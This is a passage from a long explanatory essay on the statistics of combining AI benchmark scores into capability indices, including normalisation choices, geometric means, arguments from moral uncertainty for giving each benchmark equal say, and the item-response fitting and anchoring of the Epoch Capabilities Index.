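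The other models can also affect a fixed scale if their results determine which problems count. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Dropping those 30 is a sensible way to deal with saturation, but it can reverse the order of two weaker models. If model V solves all 30 of the easier problems and 4 of the harder ones, and model W solves 26 and 6, V leads by 49 to 46 per cent on the full set, but W leads by 15 to 10 per cent on the 40 harder problems.

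Artificial Analysis lists nine new versions of the index between January and November 2026, several with different benchmarks or weights. The index's scale is fixed in that adding a model doesn't change it, but a comparison that holds in one version may not hold in the next.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Some evaluators divide each score by a single reference model's score on the same benchmark. This is the same as setting the low point at zero and the high point at the reference model's score, so each benchmark's weight is one divided by that score. Benchmarks on which the reference model does badly therefore count most.

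Suppose model A scores 20 and 80 on two benchmarks and model B scores 40 on both. Relative to A, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B averages 1.25 and A averages 1. Relative to B, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A averages 1.25 and B averages 1. Whichever model is the reference, the other looks 25 per cent better.

Computer engineers met this problem long before AI benchmarks, when they compared machines by how long they took to run a set of programs. In an example from a textbook supplement, *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, one computer appears 5.05 times as fast as another, but the other appears 5.05 times as fast when it is the reference. Ratios of 10 and 0.1, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 5.05. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that engineers should average such ratios with the geometric mean instead.

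The geometric mean of $K$ numbers is the $K$th root of their product. If $r_k$ is the reference model's score on benchmark $k$, the ratio of A's index to B's is

$$\frac{G_A}{G_B}=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k/r_k}{b_k/r_k}\right)^{1/K}=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{b_k}\right)^{1/K}$$

The reference scores cancel, so the choice of reference model can't affect the order of A and B or the ratio between their scores. In the example, the geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so the two models tie with either reference. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) uses this derivation to justify its scores for models that predict the timing of events.

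The arithmetic mean of ratios is still in use. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average relative improvement of 36.1 per cent over a baseline called Direct, across 19 pairs of models and benchmarks. It warns that a pair with a low baseline can contribute a large relative change. If a method raised one score from 2 to 6 per cent and left the other 18 unchanged, the average improvement would be 10.5 per cent.

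But with a geometric mean, a model that scores zero on one benchmark gets zero overall, however well it does on the rest. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of the software that connects language models to tools, notes this limit in its own index. It divides each score by the best score among the candidates, so adding a candidate can change the reference. This can't change the order of the other candidates if every later step uses a geometric mean, but it could if any later step uses an arithmetic mean.

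A geometric mean also gives equal value to equal proportional gains, so going from 1 to 2 per cent on a hard benchmark makes up for falling from 80 to 40 per cent on another. This may suit someone who thinks each doubling is equally hard to achieve, but few users would accept the trade. In computing, the same property means a machine can have the best geometric mean and still take longer than another to run all the programs.

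The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose model A solves 98 per cent of one benchmark and 50 per cent of another, and model B solves 99 and 45 per cent. The geometric mean of the success rates is 70.0 for A and 66.7 for B, which puts A first. The failure rates are 2 and 50 per cent for A and 1 and 55 per cent for B, and their geometric means are 10.0 and 7.4, which puts B first. An arithmetic mean would put A first both times. Elo ratings have no natural zero, and adding 300 to every rating changes their ratios, so their geometric mean depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

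Energy use suits the geometric mean much better, because it has a natural zero and every model uses some energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) takes the arithmetic mean of models' scores on seven benchmarks but the geometric mean of their energy use. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark then multiplies every model's energy index by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. In practice the choice hardly mattered, since the rank correlation between this index and an ordinary sum was at least 0.985.

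*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, shows similar agreement between rankings of 26 models. Its default is the harmonic mean, which penalises a single weak result even more than the geometric mean does. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 62 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6). Rankings by the arithmetic and geometric means had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the default ranking, and no model moved more than three places.

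### The case for equal say

Every fixed scale so far contains a judgement about how much a point on one benchmark is worth on another, and evaluators often have no good basis for that judgement. The best argument for a relative scale is that it lets evaluators avoid favouring any benchmark. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord develop this argument for moral theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

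Their problem is how to weigh moral theories against each other when unsure which is true. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we scale the two so that they assign the same values to worlds with one person, then in a world of billions the sums are so much larger than the averages that total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every question about population. If we instead match their values for worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism determines almost everything. So even a fixed reference point that seems natural isn't neutral.

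Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that theories a person is equally confident in should have equal influence on that person's decisions. More speculatively, they suggest that the same method could help a government weigh wellbeing against environmental damage, a problem closer to that of combining benchmarks.

One of their arguments is geometric. A theory that rates all options equally can't affect a decision, and a benchmark on which all models score the same can't affect a ranking. The further a benchmark's scores are from being equal, the more say it has. For a pool that scores 50, 60 and 70, the nearest set of equal scores is 60, 60 and 60. The ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets is

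$$\sqrt{(-10)^2+0^2+10^2}=14.1$$

which is $\sqrt{3}$ times the SD of 8.16. For a pool of $n$ models, the distance is always $\sqrt{n}$ times the SD, so dividing by the SD puts every benchmark at the same distance and gives each an equal say.

The scaling that gives equal say depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest single difference, equal say requires equal ranges, which min–max scaling produces. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, equal say requires dividing scores by their average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

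A separate argument against ranges is that they ignore how scores are distributed between the lowest and the highest. For example, ten models might take two benchmarks. On one, five models score 0 and five score 100. On the other, eight score 50, one scores 0 and one scores 100. The ranges are equal, so min–max scaling gives a point the same weight on both. But the first benchmark separates 25 of the 45 pairs of models by 100 points, and the second separates only one pair by that much. Z-scores partly correct this. The SDs are 50 and 22.4, so a point on the second benchmark gets 2.2 times as much weight.

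Their other main argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how much confidence a person has in each theory, and we slightly increase their confidence in one. The chance that this changes their choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value the theory assigns to them. If the choice does change, the gain by that theory's standards is proportional to the same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared. Summed over all pairs of options, the squared differences are proportional to the variance, so equal variances give every theory the same expected gain. Someone who counted only the chance of changing the choice would equalise the average absolute difference instead.

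Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind because it is the only one that both arguments support. "Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting", a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), draws on their article and recommends the method over the Borda count.

The voting argument is harder to apply to benchmarks, because it assumes we don't know what the other theories favour. An evaluator can see from the scores which benchmarks usually agree, and those benchmarks can together outweigh the others, as teaching and administration did in the dean's ratings.

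A more basic objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. Likewise, if leading models differ by only 2 points on a benchmark, they may be about equally good at it. Giving the benchmark an equal say would make those 2 points count as much as a gap of 20 elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and disagree with each other about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They defend equal say mainly as a way to decide when there is no true comparison, or when the true one would let a single extreme theory dominate. An evaluator who knows what a point on each benchmark is worth does not need it.

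Equal say also has an unavoidable drawback. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about joint work with the same three philosophers, states that any method of this general kind must depend on irrelevant alternatives, let one theory act as a dictator, or sometimes pick an option that is worse than another according to every theory. According to the post, the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

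### Which options should set the scale

A theory's variance depends on the options used to calculate it, just as a benchmark's SD depends on the pool. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish a narrow method, which uses only the options in the decision at hand, from a broad method, which uses one scale for every decision a person might face. The broad method bases that scale on the average variance over all those decisions, giving more weight to likelier ones.

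They prefer the broad method because narrow methods can produce cycles, as a pool of two models does. Narrow methods also make every decision equally important to every theory, although a choice between lying and telling the truth may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant. In benchmarks, a broad pool can show that two candidates hardly differ on coding, while a pool of only those two gives even the smallest difference full weight.

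The broad method is very hard to use because it requires a probability for every set of options a person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base these probabilities on the person's most basic prior beliefs, held before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change as the person learns more. They admit that people will often have little idea how an option compares with all possible options, but reply that they are describing which decision is correct, not giving people a procedure to follow. This is not much help to an evaluator, who needs a procedure.

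In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. Something similar can happen with benchmarks when the pool of comparison models changes between decisions. Suppose a company must choose between P and Q for one job and between R and S for another.

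| Choice | Lead on benchmark 1 | Lead on benchmark 2 | SDs in the pool | Combined lead in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 2 | −3 | 5 and 10 | 0.1 |
| R over S | −3 | 2 | 10 and 5 | 0.1 |

The company picks P and R, but Q and S together score one point more on each benchmark. This couldn't happen with a single scale for both jobs, because P would win the first choice only if a point on benchmark 1 counted at least 1.5 times as much as a point on benchmark 2, and R would win the second only if the reverse were true.

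### Choosing a pool for a decision

An evaluator's practical equivalent of the broad method is a pool of the models that users of the index might realistically choose. A model that nobody would consider should have little or no effect on the scale. This is a reason to leave E and F out of the six-model example, unless something other than their scores, such as a very low price, would make a buyer want them.

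Giving a model less weight, instead of removing it, can still leave it with a large influence on the scores. Suppose the evaluator weights each model by the chance that someone would choose it when calculating means and SDs. If E and F each count for only 2 per cent as much as the other models, they still raise the SD of benchmark 1 from 2.2 to 4.7, because the formula squares their distance from the mean. A still leads B at 5 per cent, but B leads at 6 per cent. These probabilities are uncertain, so the ranking is close to a tie.

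Different buyers can reasonably use different pools. A hospital that must run a model on its own computers can choose only models with downloadable weights, and a small firm may rule out the most expensive ones. In the FinTrace index without logical progression, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first for a buyer considering only the six leading models, while GPT-5.4 ranks first for one considering all 13. The two rankings are compatible because each gives the metrics equal influence within a different set of options.

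A pool fitted too closely to one decision has the same problems as narrow methods. If the pool were a final shortlist of two or three models, chance differences on a saturated benchmark would get a large weight, and the weights would change whenever the buyer dropped a candidate. It is safer to define the pool by a rule, such as every model released in the past year that meets the buyer's limits on price and privacy. The buyer can then freeze the means and SDs until all related decisions are complete, which also prevents the inconsistent choices in the example of P, Q, R and S.

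A buyer who knows what the model is for may do better to set the weights directly. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, and according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each one weights a set of benchmarks for that field. The benchmarks and their weights tailor the index to the buyer, without relying on the choice of comparison models.

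The buyer can also choose the low and high points by usefulness. The low point is the score below which a model is no use for the job, and the high point is the score above which further improvement has no value. Suppose these are 60 and 90 on benchmark 1, and 20 and 60 on benchmark 2. A's rescaled scores are then 1 and 0.5, for an index of 0.75, and B's are 0.8 and 0.75, for an index of 0.78, so B is slightly better for this buyer. The ranking changes only if A's or B's scores change or the buyer's needs do. But those four numbers are hard to know, since few buyers can say at what benchmark score a model becomes useful to them.

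## Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

To use a fixed scale, someone has to decide how much a point on each benchmark is worth. An item response model estimates this from the scores by working out each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Specialists in educational testing developed the method to compare students who had taken different exams. If its assumptions held exactly, a model's estimated capability would not depend on which other models evaluators had tested. The assumptions hold only roughly for AI models, so changing the comparison models can still reverse the order of two models.

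### Capability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent index of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

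Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI sets abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

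ARC-AGI sharply separates models near 145, but models far from that level all score close to 0 or 100 per cent. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

The equation becomes a straight line if we use log-odds instead of percentages:

$$\ln\frac{\mu_{m,b}}{1-\mu_{m,b}}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$$

Each extra point of capability adds $\alpha_b$ to the log-odds, however weak or strong the model already is.

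### Linking models that took different tests

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model P was tested only on benchmark 1 and scored 62 per cent. That score has log-odds of 0.49, and dividing by the slope puts P 4.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model Q was tested only on benchmark 2 and scored 50 per cent, so Q is level with that benchmark's difficulty.

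A third model, R, scores 73 per cent on benchmark 1 and 50 per cent on benchmark 2. R's capability is therefore about 10 points above the difficulty of benchmark 1 and level with the difficulty of benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is about 10 points harder. This means Q is about 5 points more capable than P.

The accuracy of this comparison depends on R. A linking model that was weak at the kind of task in benchmark 1 might have scored 60 per cent on that benchmark and 50 per cent on benchmark 2. Benchmark 2 would then look only 4 points harder, and P would lead Q by about 1 point. With many linking models, their individual strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out.

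### Why the pool would cease to matter

Suppose benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 140 and benchmark 2 a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. One pool has two weak models, with capabilities of 130 and 140. The other has two strong models, with capabilities of 150 and 160. If every model scores exactly what the equation predicts, the results are as follows.

| Pool | Scores on benchmark 1 | Scores on benchmark 2 | SDs |
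|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 27% and 50% | 12% and 27% | 11.6 and 7.5 |
| Strong models | 73% and 88% | 50% and 73% | 7.5 and 11.6 |

With z-scores, a point on benchmark 2 counts 1.5 times as much as a point on benchmark 1 in the weak pool, but 0.65 times as much in the strong pool. In log-odds, the better model in each pool leads by 1 on both benchmarks, and every model scores 1 higher on benchmark 1 than on benchmark 2. Fitting an item response model to either pool would therefore give equal slopes and the same gap in difficulty. The SDs differ only because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 100 per cent.

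Real scores also contain chance errors, so a larger pool would give more precise estimates. But if the equation were right, changing the pool wouldn't systematically raise or lower the estimates.

The benchmarks still have different weights. In the simplest version of the method, each model passes or fails each task independently. If benchmark $b$ has $n_b$ tasks and a model passes a share $x_b$ of them, its most likely capability $C$ is the one that satisfies

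$$\sum_b n_b\alpha_b x_b=\sum_b n_b\alpha_b\,\mu_b(C)$$

where $\mu_b(C)$ is the expected score at that capability. The right-hand side rises with $C$, so when two models have taken the same benchmarks, the one with the larger total on the left ranks higher. The difficulties affect both models equally and don't change their order, just as the pool means don't in a z-score index. The slope $\alpha_b$ takes the place of $1/\sigma_b$.

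In the six-model example, if the benchmarks have the same number of tasks, A ranks above B only if the slope of benchmark 1 is more than 1.67 times that of benchmark 2, the same critical ratio as before. Unlike an SD, which describes a pool of models, a slope should describe the benchmark itself.

Item response models also handle saturation better than z-scores, which can give a nearly saturated benchmark a very large weight. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simplified version of the ECI to show how precisely a single score measures capability. A score of 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 per cent implies 176, give or take 4. The margin is wider because the curve relating score to capability is so flat there that a small error in the score could correspond to a large difference in capability.

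### How Epoch AI calculates the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the index. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Item response models normally use the answers to individual questions, but they treated each whole benchmark as one item because question-level results often aren't available. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores plus a small penalty on large values.

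Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. The published ECI is the mean of a model's plausible capability values, with an interval that contains the middle 90 per cent of them. The fit uses only benchmark scores and does not assume that newer or more expensive models are better.

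A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to enter the index, whereas previously four scores of any size were enough. A model far ahead of the existing benchmarks therefore could not enter until there were enough harder ones. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 100.

The new fit allows for scores that scatter around the curve, and estimates a separate noise level $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark. It assumes that the scatter follows a beta distribution, which is a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. From Epoch AI's formula, one can work out how strongly each score pulls on a model's estimated capability. The pull is the difference between the score's log-odds and their expected value, multiplied by

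$$\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

A benchmark therefore has more influence when its slope is steep, its noise is low, and the model's expected score $\mu$ is near 50 per cent. Halving the noise from 0.10 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the benchmark's influence.

Perfect scores have infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9 per cent with 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results are sensitive to this choice of cap. The log-odds are 6.9 for a score of 99.9 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. On the curve for ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9 per cent places a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent places it 22 points above. The difference is smaller in the full fit, which allows for noise and uses the model's other scores.

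The equation doesn't fix the units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. If their estimated capabilities are $C_S$ and $C_G$, every other model gets

$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\,\frac{C_m-C_S}{C_G-C_S}$$

These two anchors have no margin of error because their positions are chosen. Every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

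### What changing the anchors does

Changing the anchors shifts and rescales all the scores in the same way, so it can't change the order of any two models. The table shows Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates under two choices of anchor, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Original estimate | Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | GPT-4 = 130, o3 = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150.0 | 153.1 |
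| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130.0 | 134.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129.0 | 133.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 130.0 |

The ECI rescales all scores by the same factor, after the fit has combined the benchmarks. Scaling each benchmark separately between two reference models can reorder models, because it rescales each benchmark by a different factor.

In the 2025 version, Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. When they used other benchmarks instead, the estimates changed slightly, probably because they fixed the scale before fitting and a penalty on large values has different effects on different scales. The current method avoids this by rescaling after fitting.

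The anchors still affect how far apart models seem. If new results showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5 per cent further apart than Epoch AI had estimated, a model at 174 would fall to 171.9 and one at 169 would fall to 167.1, even though nothing new had been learned about either. Epoch AI originally planned to try to keep these anchors as it added benchmarks, according to a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It now says that it may revisit them.

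### What refitting does

Refitting with different models or benchmarks can change the order, because it can change the slopes, difficulties and noise levels. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". Because the equation is an approximation, these shifts don't come only from chance errors. Each way in which the equation fails also makes the values depend somewhat on which models and benchmarks are included.

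The model can fail when a benchmark's scores don't follow the assumed logistic curve. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can put a ceiling on its scores. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, but one task in twenty has a wrong answer in the key, so each score is 0.95 times the value on the logistic curve. Two models with capabilities of 140 and 150 would score 25.5 and 47.5 per cent, and fitting the standard equation to those scores gives a slope of 0.097. Two models at 170 and 180 would score 83.7 and 90.5 per cent, which gives a slope of only 0.062.

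This flaw could reverse the order of A and B. If benchmark 1 had it and the slope of benchmark 2 stayed at 0.05, the ratio of the slopes would be 1.94 in a pool of weak models and 1.24 in a pool of strong ones. A and B tie at the critical ratio of 1.67, so A would rank higher with the weak pool and B with the strong one.

Another problem is that models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests recognition of places from images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. As Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out, the ECI measures a benchmark's difficulty by how well language models do on it, not how well people do. A pool full of good coders therefore makes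 coding benchmarks look easy.

Suppose one developer's models, at a capability of 150, score 60 per cent on a coding benchmark and 40 per cent on a vision benchmark, both with slopes of 0.1. If these models make up the whole pool, the coding benchmark has a difficulty of 146 and the vision benchmark 154. If the pool contains only a rival's models with the opposite strengths, the difficulties swap. Two new models then each score 50 per cent, one on the coding benchmark alone and the other on the vision benchmark alone. The model tested on vision leads by 8 points with the first pool and trails by 8 with the rival's pool. As with missing z-scores, the effect is smaller when the new models have taken more of the same tests.

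The mix of developers also affects the noise levels. In a pool of similar models, scores on the coding benchmark would lie close to the curve. Adding models with other strengths would scatter the scores and reduce the benchmark's influence on the index. Like a first principal component, the index therefore gives more weight to benchmarks on which the models' scores are close to what their other scores predict.

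The choice of benchmarks matters even if the pool of models stays the same. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions and answers. They tested the robustness of their results by dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 capability units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95 per cent of results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the trend across many models, but it doesn't test whether the top two models would stay in the same order.

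Which model ranks first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

### Recorded shifts and close leaders

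In the 11 November 2026 issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. They say that switching to a Bayesian fit moved models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average and did not notably change any leading model's score. New benchmark results or the addition of other models to the data are therefore more likely to explain most of the increase. The three-point increase is larger than the lead Astra had over Fable 5.1, so ECI values are best compared within a single edition.

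The same newsletter ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a record score of 174. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two models at the top of the index.

Leads have sometimes been much smaller than the uncertainty. In a table from mid-2026, before the Bayesian update, Epoch AI gave these values.

| Model | ECI | Interval |
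|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 158.43 to 170.30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 158.16 to 169.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 156.38 to 165.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.27 | 154.62 to 165.90 |

GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.29 points, but its interval was almost 12 points wide, so that evidence didn't justify calling it the best model. The overlap between all four intervals doesn't by itself show that the order is uncertain. An error in the distance between the anchors, for instance, would move all four scores up or down together without changing their order.

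The Bayesian fit deals with this by comparing models directly. It draws many sets of plausible values, and the share of draws in which one model is ahead of another is the probability that it is more capable. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

These probabilities are conditional on the equation and the set of benchmarks. The 99 per cent figure means that Astra almost certainly has the higher general ECI, but Astra could still trail on a different selection of tests. The figure is therefore compatible with Lee's finding that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software.

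### Adding people and effort settings

A rebuild of the index in September 2026 added people to the pool, in nine groups ranging from average humans to committees of experts. Its values for leading models differed from Epoch AI's for three reasons. It used more benchmarks overall but left out eight that people find easy. It treated each effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark and publishes one value. The human results also affected the fit.

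Combining a model's settings stops it from counting several times in the pool, but the published value then describes the model at its best. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.63 at both its lowest and highest listed settings, so a buyer who plans to use the cheap setting learns little from that figure.

The rebuild left out the eight benchmarks because people and AI models find different things hard. Most people score almost perfectly on the puzzles in ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both. A second version gave each test-taker four separate abilities and put the benchmarks back, but scores filled only 6 per cent of the table and repeated runs gave conflicting results. The fit became more stable with added assumptions, including that a domain expert is at least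 as good as a generalist at everything, but four of the ten runs still placed some of the human groups differently.

AI developers also have their own versions of the index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety report for those models, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". Scores from a company's version and the public one are comparable only if both come from the same fit, or if someone has checked that the two versions give the same scores to the models they share. Matching the scores of the anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would not be enough, because the scores of every other model could still differ.

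### Does each point mean the same amount?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete.

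In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects that the statistical model's assumptions, not the data, determine the size of each unit. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 27 to 50 per cent worth one unit and the step from 50 to 88 per cent worth two. A different curve would give these steps different sizes, and the scores may not show which curve is right.

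Results from Ho and colleagues support this. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted about equally well. The line explained 86.8 per cent of the variance in scores, and the curve explained 86.4 per cent. Going from 88 to 95 per cent takes the same gain in capability as going from 43 to 50 on the straight line, but more than three times as much on the logistic curve.

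Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks have steeper slopes or favour different skills, progress on the index can speed up or slow down because the tests have changed. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of leading models' capabilities nearly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around the same time as models trained to reason, and that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. These changes in the benchmarks could explain some of the apparent acceleration, though Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive.

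For someone choosing between two models, unequal units matter less than this change in what the index measures, because stretching part of the scale doesn't change the models' ranking. But if Epoch AI added many hard coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding would rise, partly because coding had become a larger part of "general capability".

Lewis also considers the Rasch model, a stricter item response model in which all benchmarks have the same slope. The weights in the simple pass-or-fail version would then depend only on the number of tasks, and models that had taken the same tasks would rank by how many they passed, regardless of which other models were included. But a set of benchmarks with equal slopes would be hard to build, and the units would still measure success on test questions, which may be a poor guide to success at anything else. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch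 AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
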